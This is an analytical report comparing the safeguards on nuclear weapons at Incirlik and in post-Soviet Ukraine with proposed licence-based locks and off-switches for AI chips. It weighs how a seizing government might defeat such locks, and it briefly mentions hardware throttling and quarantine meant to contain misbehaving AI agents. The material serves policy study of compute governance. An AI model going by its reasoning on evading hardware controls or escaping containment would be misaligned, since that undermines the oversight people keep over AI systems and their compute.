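The Turkish government showed how much control it had without approaching the vaults. It could stop all flights and cut off mains power for a week, which matters for a site that depends on cameras, sensors and lights. Its police could enter the base whenever they chose. They stayed out of American buildings, although nothing at the base could have kept the Turkish army out for long.

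The halt to flights affected the weapons' security most. Clark had said that the United States could remove the bombs quickly if the situation worsened. But on 16 July no aircraft could leave, and a transport sent to collect the bombs would have needed Turkey's permission or had to defy its air force. Reinforcements for the guards would have had the same problem. By ordering air traffic control to stop flights, Turkey could greatly lengthen the time the locks had to hold.

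If the bombs had command disable, the Americans could still have disabled them in place, without aircraft or permission. But the custodians would have had to recognize that a seizure had begun. When Incirlik lost power on the first night of the coup attempt, the Americans there could not have known immediately whether plotters, the government or a fault was responsible.

### The evacuation debate of 2019

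The question of whether to remove the bombs came up again in October 2019, when Turkish forces invaded northern Syria. The New York Times reported that American officials had quietly reviewed plans to evacuate them from Incirlik. One senior official told the newspaper that the weapons were now essentially Erdogan's "hostages". Flying them out would in effect end the alliance with Turkey, but leaving them would prolong a danger that the United States should have eliminated years earlier.

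Kristensen, who quoted the report in the Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent*, had heard that several reviews had already taken place since 2016. He blamed the delay for the dilemma. A withdrawal in calmer years could have looked like one more reduction in the European stockpile. The United States had already made such a reduction in Turkey around 2005, when it shipped home 40 bombs kept for delivery by Turkish aircraft. After Turkey invaded Syria, any withdrawal would look like a judgment of Erdogan.

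He also answered political objections to removing the bombs. He doubted that they kept Turkey in NATO, since relations were worsening while the bombs were there. Other host countries had not demanded withdrawals when American bombs left Greece in 2001 and England about five years later, though some officials feared they would if the bombs left Turkey. The bombs could move to vaults in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, which had 96 empty places, but he expected public opposition there and thought the bombs would more likely return to the United States.

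The Greek and British examples are good evidence against the idea that one withdrawal would lead to others, but weaker evidence against Rademaker's worry, because neither removal came days after an open quarrel with the host. Washington could have told Athens that the bombs were surplus, but Ankara would hardly have believed that explanation in October 2019.

Removing the weapons would have been fairly simple if Turkey had allowed it. Only one Air Force unit, the 4th Airlift Squadron in Washington state, is authorised to fly nuclear weapons, and it uses large C-17 transports. Satellite images from December 2017 and March 2019 show a C-17 parked outside the gate of the NATO area, with armoured vehicles around it. In the 2017 images, taken moments apart, a truck that may be towing a weapons trailer passes through the gate and turns towards the aircraft's open ramp.

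These may have been real shipments or drills, and the images don't show which. Even drills would have helped make a final withdrawal look routine, but the flights still needed Turkish airspace. The Air Force had also sent an extra security squadron from Aviano in Italy because of "regional turmoil and government instability", according to one of Kristensen's Air Force sources.

### Whether the bombs are still there

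Rumours that the United States had removed the bombs began soon after the coup attempt. One false rumour was that they were going to Romania, and there were reports in late 2017 that they had been quietly removed. NTI mentions unconfirmed reports of a removal but estimates that about 20 bombs remain. In 2019, officials told The New York Times about plans to evacuate the bombs, implying that some were still there.

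The number of US nuclear weapons at Incirlik seems to have fallen. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2021*, Kristensen and Korda (2021) cut their estimate from as many as 50 to about 20, which they thought a single C-17 could carry. The Federation of American Scientists team has since estimated 20 to 30, both in *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) and in its survey of US forces as of February 2026. Nobody has announced a reduction or said when it took place.

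In July 2023, officers from the Air Force's European office for nuclear deterrence visited Incirlik and discussed its "surety mission", the military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control. This is the best official clue that the base still has a nuclear mission. Kristensen and colleagues also point to continuing construction at nuclear storage sites in Turkey. These clues suggest that the base can hold weapons and is meant to be able to, but they do not prove that any are in the vaults. The team's count of shelters with vaults rose from 25 in Kristensen's 2015 article to 33 in its 2025 survey, although both put 21 inside the new fence.

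Any bombs now at Incirlik are probably not the ones that were there in 2016, because by January 2025 the United States had finished replacing its older bombs in Europe with the B61-12. Transport aircraft would have had to bring the new bombs to Turkey and take the old ones away, with Turkey's consent. The United States could have used the exchange to leave the vaults empty without a public break, but the FAS team believes it chose to restock them. Kristensen had said in 2019 that restocking would amount to a fresh commitment to keeping weapons in Turkey.

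The war with Iran then put the base at risk from outside. NATO defences shot down missiles heading for Turkey on 4, 9 and 13 March 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Turkey says NATO defenses intercepted third missile from Iran* (2026). Sirens sounded at Incirlik a few hours before Turkey confirmed the third interception, Gercek (2026) reports in *Turkey confirms third ballistic missile from Iran shot down*. A fourth missile followed. Iran denied targeting Turkey, and the Turkish defence ministry did not say where it thought the fourth missile was heading, according to Arab News' *Turkiye says NATO defenses down missile from Iran*. The newest public estimate of the bombs describes the situation in February, before these attacks, so it cannot show whether the United States moved any afterwards.

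Turkey has kept control over how others use the base. It said that the United States had not flown from Incirlik in its air campaign against Iran, according to The Nightly's *NATO shoots down Iranian ballistic missile after it enters Turkish airspace*. The Turkish Armed Forces have also said that every facility there is Turkish property and that Turkey has authority over all security, according to TRT World's *Incirlik Air Base remains under full Turkish control, military statement says*. Taken literally, this conflicts with the Congressional Research Service's 2016 description of the United States as responsible for guarding the bombs. The statement may be meant for a domestic audience, since it does not mention nuclear weapons.

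The American wing was still at Incirlik on 18 May 2026, when the US and Turkish ambassadors to NATO toured the base together. The US military's account of the visit, *U.S. and Turkish Ambassadors to NATO visit Incirlik Air Base* (DVIDS, 2026), describes the wing as ready to help Turkey "sustain any NATO mission required" and does not mention the vaults.

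## Soviet weapons in Ukraine, 1991–1996

Ukraine took possession of Soviet nuclear weapons, which no NATO host has ever done with American ones, as far as the public record shows. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the new state had thousands of nuclear weapons on its soil. Within about a year, most of the troops who looked after the remaining weapons answered to Kyiv, but only Moscow could order and authorize a launch. Unlike Turkey in 2016, Ukraine held the weapons for years, so it had time to work on whatever stopped it from using them.

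The fullest account is Mariana Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), based on archives and interviews. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) reviews the book, and Budjeryn replied with some corrections. Steven Pifer, one of the reviewers, took part in the negotiations as an American diplomat. The National Security Archive has also published declassified American, Ukrainian and Russian documents on the diplomacy. The technical side is less well documented, partly because Budjeryn could not access the Ukrainian defence ministry's records.

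### What Ukraine inherited

Budjeryn's doctoral dissertation lists the long-range weapons by type. (The dissertation is Budjeryn (2016), *The Power of the NPT*.)

| Weapon | Number | Warheads | Where it was designed and built |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SS-24 intercontinental missile | 46 | 460 | Ukraine |
| SS-19 intercontinental missile | 130 | 780 | Russia |
| AS-15 cruise missile, carried by bombers | 588 | 588 | Russia |

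That makes at least 1,828 warheads, since the bases may also have held spare missiles. Pifer puts the total at about 1,900. The 44 bombers could carry at most 302 cruise missiles at once, so about half of the cruise missiles would have had to go on a second flight.

Ukraine also had 2,633 tactical weapons in September 1991, according to the dissertation, or 2,883 according to the later book. They included bombs, torpedoes and warheads for short-range missiles. On either count, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, after the United States and Russia.

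Ukraine could build missiles. It had the world's largest missile factory, in Dnipropetrovsk, and a company in Kharkiv that made guidance and control systems. But it had no warhead factory, no plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and no test site.

### How Kyiv took over the forces

In December 1991 the former Soviet republics formed the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association that was supposed to command the nuclear forces jointly. The Russian president would decide whether to use the weapons, with the approval of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, whom he would reach on a special telephone line. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had already told the US Secretary of State, James Baker, that joint control over launching the weapons was impossible. Yeltsin expected the other leaders to be "satisfied with having telephones", according to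 Budjeryn.

Real control depended on a briefcase that Mikhail Gorbachev passed to Yeltsin on 25 December. Its holder needed a physical key and a six-digit code to activate the system that authorized a launch. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had neither the briefcase nor the code.

Kyiv took over nearly everything else during 1992. In February, a regiment of tanker pilots at the Uzin bomber base declared loyalty to Ukraine and refused an order to fly their aircraft to Russia. Mycio, a journalist who visited the base, found one very young recruit guarding the gate. Also in February, Ukraine declined to help pay for the CIS strategic forces, and in March it stayed out of the joint armed forces.

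In the spring Kravchuk put the missile troops under Ukraine's new defence ministry, which then paid and housed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Wants Own Finger on Nuclear Button* (1993). Budjeryn's book said the three central warhead stores stayed under Moscow's control, but in her reply to the reviewers she accepted that these, too, had passed to Ukraine's armed forces in 1992. Retired Russian officers told Pifer that Ukrainians had sole custody of the stored warheads, and that they had trusted the Ukrainian officers because they had served with them.

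In effect, Ukraine had taken over the weapons by decree, although it did not regard this as a seizure. The Soviet Union, which had owned them, no longer existed, and Ukraine claimed a share of its property as a successor state. Russia rejected the claim, and in July 1993 Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, proclaimed ownership. Russia was therefore the "owner state" only in the sense that it controlled the use of the weapons.

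### A veto without a switch

Kravchuk first wanted the power to stop a launch. Serhij Semenets, a member of parliament, told the Los Angeles Times that Moscow could fire missiles from Ukraine without Ukrainian approval, and that the United States would then strike back at Ukraine. He did not know who would control the launch button if Yeltsin fell. The men who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991 had reportedly taken his nuclear briefcase. A host country that can't use the weapons because another capital holds the code is still exposed to the decisions of whoever controls that capital.

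Kravchuk asked Ukrainian specialists for a "blocking button", but they could not make one work, so he settled for a procedure. If a launch order from Moscow reached the headquarters of the 43rd Rocket Army in Vinnytsia, in central Ukraine, the army's commander, General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, would telephone Kravchuk. The two men shared a spoken code, and Mikhtyuk was not supposed to carry out the order without it, but nothing physically prevented him from doing so.

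The veto therefore depended on Mikhtyuk's loyalty, and accounts differ on whether he had taken an oath to Ukraine. In late 1993 Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that all the relevant personnel had taken the oath in 1992. Budjeryn's book dates the senior missile commanders' oaths to February 1994. The newspaper reported in April 1993 that the commander in Vinnytsia had not pledged loyalty to Ukraine, which supports her account.

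Some members of parliament had cruder ideas, such as dumping sand on the missile silos. This would not have given Ukraine a usable weapon, but a host can block a weapon much more easily than it can gain control of it. Yuri Kostenko, who led the parliamentary commission on disarmament, described the situation as a stalemate: "Russia has the launch button, but it cannot remove the weapons" without military force.

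### The tactical weapons left first

Russia had removed all the tactical weapons from Ukraine by May 1992, four years before the last long-range warheads left. It is unclear whether the tactical weapons had PALs. Budjeryn's book states that all Soviet tactical weapons did. But General Evgenii Maslin, who headed the Russian directorate in charge of nuclear warheads, wrote that Russia's own forces were not fully equipped with PALs until 1993. Sinovets, one of the book's reviewers, concludes that the weapons in Ukraine probably had none, or that Russian officers could not be sure they did.

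Moscow wanted these weapons back quickly. When Kravchuk suspended the transfers in February 1992, Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons might be destroyed where they were. Ukraine's defence ministry, still under heavy Russian influence, soon resumed the shipments without the civilian leaders' consent. The Soviet military had begun pulling tactical weapons out of restless republics as early as 1989. Rioters allegedly came close to seizing a nuclear storage site near Baku, Azerbaijan, in the winter of 1990.

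Moscow removed the weapons whose locks it could rely on least, as the United States had done at one overseas location in 1974. Doubts about the locks only partly explain Russia's haste. Tactical weapons are also easier to move than missiles in silos, and the republics had agreed in December 1991 to withdraw the tactical weapons by July 1992.

### How long would Ukraine have needed?

Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to become able to use the remaining weapons range from a few months to a year and a half, but they do not all measure the same thing.

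- Senior Russian officers told Time magazine, while Ukraine was still refusing to ratify the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), that deciphering the electronic codes would take six months to a year. They thought Ukraine was concentrating on its cruise missiles and bombs.
- Some estimates from late 1993 had Ukraine breaking the release codes between December 1993 and March 1994, and saw no fundamental obstacle.
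- Budjeryn wrote in a 2016 article that Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to establish full operational control.

The first two estimates cover only the codes. For full operational control, Ukraine would presumably also have had to retarget the missiles, which had been aimed at the United States, and build its own system for sending launch orders. That may be why Budjeryn's figure is the longest. It is unclear from any of the three whether engineers would have worked out the codes, replaced the electronics that checked them or rebuilt the warheads, which are very different jobs. Kharkiv's guidance engineers and the designers in Dnipropetrovsk would have been most useful on the SS-24, which Ukraine had built itself.

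The bomber weapons were probably the easiest for Ukraine to use. Ukrainian crews flew the aircraft and Ukrainian units looked after the warheads, so Kyiv needed to defeat only the PAL on each weapon. Missiles in silos also depended on a launch system that Moscow controlled. But William Martel, who studied the case in the 1990s, thought that by early 1994 the PALs were the only remaining barrier for both missiles and bombers.

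These are guesses by outsiders, some of whom had a stake in the answer. Russian officers who wanted American help in getting the warheads back had good reason to make Ukraine sound close to having a working bomb. They also said that Kyiv was doing everything it could to break the codes, but Robin Möser, another of the book's reviewers, writes that Ukraine never tried to gain operational control. According to Sinovets, who interviewed him in 2016, Kravchuk had apparently been interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent. He could have been interested without there being a serious programme, and nobody has published evidence of one.

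The dispute over whether Ukraine could have used the weapons has continued since Russia's invasion. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that they could not have deterred anyone because Moscow kept command of them. It quotes an official American history as saying that the "preplanned launch codes" stayed in the rocket army's underground command centres. Those centres were in Ukraine, which complicates Cato's case. The codes may have been useless without a signal from Moscow, but Ukraine would have had them to work on. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* claims that newly found records contradict the idea that Ukraine lacked the technical ability to operate the weapons.

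Ukraine had no usable nuclear deterrent in 1992, but it had the engineers and the time to try to build one.

### The uranium inside a locked warhead

A state that cannot break a warhead's lock can still take the warhead apart and salvage the nuclear material, which neither a code nor tamper response protects. Salvage would have made up for Ukraine's worst shortage, the lack of an enrichment plant, because the uranium in the warheads was already highly enriched. Ukraine would still have needed people who could design and make new warheads, a factory, and a way to check that the warheads worked. Rebuilding them would almost certainly have taken longer than breaking the codes, and the published estimates do not cover it.

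Kravchuk asked the United States to pay for a plant in Ukraine to dismantle the warheads. Sinovets points out that the plant might also have let Ukraine rebuild them in an emergency. Under the final agreement, the warheads went to Russia instead, which ruled that out.

The uranium in the warheads was also worth money, since a processing plant could dilute it into fuel for power stations. American officials avoided arguing over who owned the warheads, but accepted that Ukraine had a right to the commercial value of the uranium. Although the locks had kept Ukraine from using the weapons, Kyiv still had valuable material to sell.

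### The bargaining of 1992–1994

Ukraine had declared in 1990, before independence, that it would be free of nuclear weapons, and in May 1992 it promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without them. It had not agreed on a date or on what it would get in return. Pifer describes four questions that negotiators had to settle: what would protect Ukraine afterwards, who would get the value of the uranium, who would pay to destroy the missiles and bombers, and where that work would happen.

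Russia and Ukraine first negotiated mainly with each other. After a summit between Yeltsin and Kravchuk failed in September 1993, the United States joined as a full party. In November the Rada ratified START with so many conditions that Washington and Moscow both rejected the ratification. But according to a list of negotiating steps published by the National Security Archive, Ukraine began deactivating its most modern missiles, the SS-24s, within days of that vote, before it had a deal.

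The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia, which would compensate it for the uranium with fuel rods. The United States would pay to eliminate the missiles, silos and bombers. Ukraine would also receive security assurances once it had joined the NPT. It joined in December 1994, when Russia, Britain and the United States gave the assurances in the Budapest Memorandum. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

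These dates suggest that the locks alone did not keep the weapons unusable. Kyiv took over the missile troops in the spring of 1992, so even Budjeryn's 18 months would have ended in the autumn of 1993, before the Trilateral Statement. The last warhead left more than two years after the Statement. If the estimates are roughly right, a determined Ukrainian effort could have defeated the controls while the talks were still going on. The weapons stayed unusable because Kyiv, as far as anyone has shown, did not make that effort.

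### What kept Ukraine from trying

Ukraine had strong financial and technical reasons to settle. Its economy was in a deep slump, and the weapons were ageing and would eventually have needed replacements that it could not make. Time reported that Ukraine had stopped Russian engineers from doing routine maintenance on the missiles, and that Russian officers worried about their condition. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) sums up the exchange by saying that Ukraine gave up deteriorating warheads in return for fuel rods, forgiveness of oil and gas debts, and international standing.

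Outside pressure was just as important. In 1991 the United States made clear that it would not recognize the republics without a satisfactory answer about the weapons, and it recognized them only after they agreed to keep the weapons under a single control. President Clinton called Kravchuk six days after taking office to press for ratification of START and the NPT, according to The National Interest. The NPT did not allow the temporary nuclear status that some members of the Rada wanted. Budjeryn's book, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, calls the treaty "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to challenge. Keeping the weapons would also have put Ukraine's Western aid and loans at risk.

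Budjeryn thinks that even if the tactical weapons had no PALs, this would probably have made little difference to Ukraine's decision, and that physical custody of the warheads didn't affect it much either. Belarus and Kazakhstan also had long-range missiles under Moscow's control, but gave them up with less argument. Since the controls were much the same in all three countries, they cannot explain why Ukraine held out longer. Ukraine's worse relations with Russia explain that better.

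The controls may still help explain why Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all gave up the weapons. The controls left all three without a usable arsenal at independence. Otherwise, Ukraine could have had a deterrent simply by refusing to hand the weapons over. Instead, it would have had to start a programme it couldn't afford, in defiance of both Washington and Moscow, and either might have found out and responded during the year or so the work took. The delay and expense gave the other pressures to disarm time to work.

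Ukraine's government did not expect a war when it gave up the weapons. Budjeryn found no widespread fear in Kyiv in the early 1990s that Russia would launch a major invasion, and Pifer thinks disarmament could have turned out differently if there had been such fear. The US Army's Strategic Studies Institute described the guarantees Ukraine received as "very limited" at the time. Russia broke its assurances in 2014 and again in 2022, so a host country in Ukraine's position today would have much more reason to use the delay the locks create to try to defeat them.

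## Locks for AI chips: expiring licences and embedded off-switches

The missiles in Ukraine needed a signal from Moscow to launch. An AI chip is already running when a seizure begins and will keep running for whoever controls the building, so the owner state has to find a way to stop it.

### Why a remote "off" signal fails

A captor can block a remote shutdown command, the simplest kind of off-switch, because the captor controls every route to the chips. Soldiers can pull out the network cables in the first hour. Engineers can later move the machines into a shielded room, or to a site the owner doesn't know about. Training a model needs no link to the outside world, so the captor gives up little by going offline.

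James Petrie, who has published some of the most detailed designs for chip locks, starts from this problem in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). In his design, the chip runs only while it keeps receiving permission. This works like the deadman's switch on a train, which stops the train when the driver lets go of a lever. A captor who cuts the cables therefore also cuts off the permissions the chip needs to run.

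An AI chip can get its permission to run from an expiring licence. O'Gara and colleagues divide any such system into a licence for a set amount of work, a meter that counts the work, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Only the licence has to come from outside the chip. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, describes a slow loop, in which an authority periodically decides online whether to sign a new licence, and a fast one, in which the chip constantly measures its own use without needing a network.

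A remote command may still help against other threats. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that slow a chip while it runs, mainly to restrain an AI system that misbehaves. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator, and found that cutting a single memory resource to an eighth could reduce performance by up to 80 percent. The circuits could respond to a signal from an outside authority, but Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an adversary might block it, and a captor certainly would. Even if the signal got through, 100,000 chips running at a fifth of their normal speed would still do as much work as 20,000 at full speed.

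### The firmware licence of 2024

An earlier design, quicker but weaker, puts the licence check into firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Petrie (2024) describes it in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*.

The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. A regulator signs it cryptographically, so nobody else can produce a valid one. When the chip starts, it checks for an unused licence with its own identity number and a valid signature. It records the serial number so the licence can't be reused, then starts counting down the cycles. At zero, it stops and checks for another licence. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

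This design's main advantage is that it could be available soon. Petrie thought an update might allow existing chips to support it within a year, if they had certain common security features. Nvidia's public documentation suggested that the H100 had them.

The design has weaknesses against seizure. The chip has to record which licences it has used in memory that nobody can rewrite, and Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If a chip has 100 spare bits and each licence uses one, daily licences would exhaust them in a little over three months. He suggests making each licence allow more use, but a captor could then also run the chip for longer on a single licence. Operators could also stockpile unused licences, which a captor could then use. The regulator can limit this by requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before signing new ones.

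More seriously, the lock depends on a few security features, and each chip has only one copy of each. Petrie acknowledges that the lock would be vulnerable to physical attack, although he thinks such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He presents the design as a first step, with more secure hardware to follow in two to four years.

### The embedded off-switch, step by step

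The 2025 design moves the check into the chip's circuitry and repeats it thousands of times. Petrie scatters small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across the chip. Each block does some simple job that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right. To keep doing that job, each block needs its own licence:

1. The block generates a random number, and the chip sends it out to the authorizer, the party that holds the signing key.
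2. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature.
4. If the signature is genuine, the block raises its stored usage allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip can no longer compute correctly until a new licence arrives.

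The random number prevents a captor from recording old licences and using them again. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that even with 36 trillion old licences, the chance of a new number matching one of them is about 10⁻²⁵. That many licences would exist after five years if a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block took two licences a day.

The authorizer signs licences using public-key cryptography, with a private key that it keeps secret. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. A captor who takes the block apart could find the public key but could not use it to sign a licence.

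Because each block checks its own licences, the equipment that carries the messages doesn't have to be trustworthy. The random numbers and licences can travel through the captor's network, by satellite, or by courier on a storage device. A site that deliberately stays offline can therefore take part, as long as somebody brings it new licences in time.

The allowance also starts at zero every time the chip powers up. A captor who moves the chips has to unplug them, which erases whatever was left of their licences. A power cut like the one at Incirlik in 2016 would lock every chip of this kind unless backup power took over without a gap. The legitimate operator would likewise need new licences for the whole site after an ordinary blackout.

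### Why thousands of blocks change the odds

The part of each block that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and Petrie puts the whole block at under 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of them.

An attacker usually needs only one way into a computer system, while the defender has to guard them all. Petrie argues that embedded blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the chip. The table shows how much this could matter if the attacker has a fixed chance of defeating any one block cleanly, each attempt is independent, and a single failure ruins the chip.

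| Chance of defeating one block | Chip with 1 block | Chip with 100 blocks | Chip with 10,000 blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 99% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

A captor with 100,000 chips and a method that works on 99.9 percent of blocks would end up with four or five usable chips. With a method that works on 99.99 percent, he would have about 37,000. The blocks therefore give much less protection against a nearly perfect method.

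The assumption that one failure ruins the chip may be too strict. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must get past every block, and in another that the attacker must disable most of them. Manufacturers already sell accelerators with some faulty sections switched off, so a chip with a few dead areas might still be useful to whoever seized it.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because ten thousand copies of one circuit share its design errors, and a method that exploits such an error might work on all of them. Petrie proposes mixing several designs in the same chip. Some blocks could use different cryptography, including kinds meant to withstand quantum computers. Others could use no cryptography and instead check whether the licence contains the right pieces of a long secret that only the block and the authorizer share.

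That last variant would become less secure with each licence. In Petrie's example, a block has 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence reveals 50 of them. After about 100 licences, half the secret could be public. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits, and with a one-second delay between guesses, trying every possibility would take about a year. The delay limits guessing, as a PAL's limited-try feature does, but without the risk of disabling the device.

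Other engineers would put a single guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this design with the embedded blocks. If someone breaks in, the enclosure can wipe its secrets or permanently disable the chip, much like tamper response in a PAL. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. The cheapest approach would adapt the usage counters that chips already have. Ansari rates it the weakest against an adversary, because those counters were designed for finding faults and are accessible through firmware.

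### What the lock could stop

Petrie presents the embedded off-switch as a design, with no prototype or tests, so his argument that the blocks would resist attack rests on reasoning about what attackers might try.

The main threat he considers is a secret project with about $1 billion and skilled hardware engineers, but no government behind it, that tries to unlock chips at scale without anyone noticing. He treats a state that has the chips and attacks them openly as the "ambitious" case. A host government that seizes a data centre falls into this second case. It does not need to hide its laboratories or equipment purchases, may have helped design or make the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

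Petrie's aim is also limited to preventing the unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more. By that standard, the design has not failed if a captor unlocks a few hundred. This makes sense for chips because a few hundred cannot train a leading model in a reasonable time, whereas a single unlocked bomb would be a catastrophe.

Today's chip security is a poor guide to how well such a lock would resist attack. O'Gara and colleagues note that engineers have mostly worked to protect a chip's user from outsiders, while here the user may be the attacker. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly notes that manufacturers don't usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Researchers have repeatedly published attacks, including physical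 ones, that defeated security features in commercial chips.

Chip locks could at least have a public record of testing, which PALs lack. In his 2024 paper, Petrie called for outside auditors to review the design and independent researchers to try to break it. His reason was that chip makers might care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers than about making the lock strong.

Ansari argues that chips under a treaty don't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves reliable evidence, as it does under the international system of nuclear inspections. This standard is sensible for catching a government that cheats in secret, but it offers no protection once a government has openly seized the building.

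A captor also has plenty of chips to practise on. A captor who ruins 1,000 of 100,000 chips loses one percent of them, compared with a quarter for one who ruins five of twenty bombs.

An attacker might also target the signing key instead of the chips, since whoever has the key can license every chip that depends on it, however many blocks each chip contains. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft does not unlock them all.

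Separate keys would also let the owner respond to a seizure by destroying every copy of the key for the seized batch. Nobody could then sign another licence for those chips, even under threat. Petrie lists the loss of all the keys as a danger, because it would disable the chips permanently. An owner that has given up hope of recovering the chips could use this deliberately, as a form of command disable that works from any distance and needs no custodian at the site.

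The lock can also shut out a chip's rightful owner by mistake. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each has a billion blocks. If each block had a one-in-a-billion chance per day of stopping by mistake, about one chip would fail daily. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts from security hardware could disrupt training in a large cluster.

Operators of offline sites may also object to sending out random-looking numbers, because someone could hide stolen data in them. Petrie puts the volume at about 10 kilobytes per chip, though 10,000 blocks that each send a 128-bit number would produce 160 kilobytes.

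### Nobody seems to have built one

As of early December 2026, no chip maker appears to have built such a lock. In an April survey of twenty ways to control AI hardware, Ansari rated off-switches in chips as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ma and Forzani wrote in July that enforcement mechanisms were still largely policy proposals, but they relied on surveys like Ansari's, so their statement adds little independent evidence.

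Nvidia denies that its chips have kill switches, and its *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* rejects them as single points of failure. When the company later offered customers software for tracking their chips, it said that no feature in the chips allows Nvidia or a remote actor to disable them, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Software Service Tracks GPU Location*. Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers. Still, Sharma (2026), in the November newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, knew of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel had acknowledged remotely disabling chips over an export violation.

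The term "kill switch" can mislead here. *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes Sentry, a product that can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds when the agent crosses a security boundary. Sentry is meant to contain misbehaving software and does not make the chip depend on a licence, so it would not keep a captor from using the hardware.

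The nearest commercial products restrict particular features of a chip. Intel On Demand customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of their processors. Petrie compares his firmware scheme with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, and thinks his would be simpler because the chip would not have to detect what kind of task it was running. These products show that manufacturers can sell chips with built-in restrictions, but they enforce a company's commercial terms on its own customers. Nothing suggests that the manufacturers designed them to resist a government that had seized a data centre.

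The law does not yet require such locks. The pending Chip Security Act in the United States would help officials locate chips but not disable them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require operating licences.

Locked chips would take years to arrive even if work began promptly. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the first locked chips would arrive between mid-2028 and early 2031, and wide use would follow between mid-2032 and early 2035. Meanwhile, O'Gara and colleagues point out, manufacturers keep adding to the stock of chips without locks.

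An owner that fears a seizure could fill one exposed site with locked chips as soon as they existed, without waiting for the whole stock of chips to be replaced. It would need to make sure that every chip there had a lock, which the United States failed to do for its nuclear weapons in Europe before 1974.

### A worked example: 100,000 seized chips

The value of a lock to the owner depends on how much work the captor can still get out of the chips. The example below gives a rough idea, and every number in it is an assumption:

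- The captor takes 100,000 accelerators in working order, about as many as a leading developer used in 2025.
- Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak.
- The authorizer renewed all the licences just before the seizure, which is the worst case for the owner.
- The captor keeps the power on and has the staff and data to use every chip at once.
- He also finds a way to unlock 100 chips a day. Each chip starts work on the day he unlocks it and never stops. Nobody knows what the real rate would be.

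A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, does about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. A seven-day licence would give the captor about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations before the chips stopped. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, so the captor could just about finish a training run of that size. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and is now far behind the leading models, but newer training methods would produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

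A one-day licence leaves a seventh as much, about 3.5 × 10²⁴. If the seizure came at a random moment between renewals, the captor would get half of either amount on average.

An allowance measured in clock cycles works almost like a deadline, because the clock keeps ticking while the chip sits idle. A seven-day licence would run out on a captor who needed two weeks to get organized. The embedded blocks count operations instead, so he could leave the chips idle with the power on and use the allowance when he was ready. *Resourced Authority* describes a licence with an expiry as well as a budget, which would prevent this if the chip had a clock that the captor could not stop or turn back.

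The next stage, unlocking the chips, is slower. On the first day 100 chips are running, on the second day 200, and on the fiftieth 5,000. That adds up to 127,500 days of work by a single chip, or about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Without a lock, the full cluster would have done about 1.7 × 10²⁶ in the same 50 days, roughly forty times as much.

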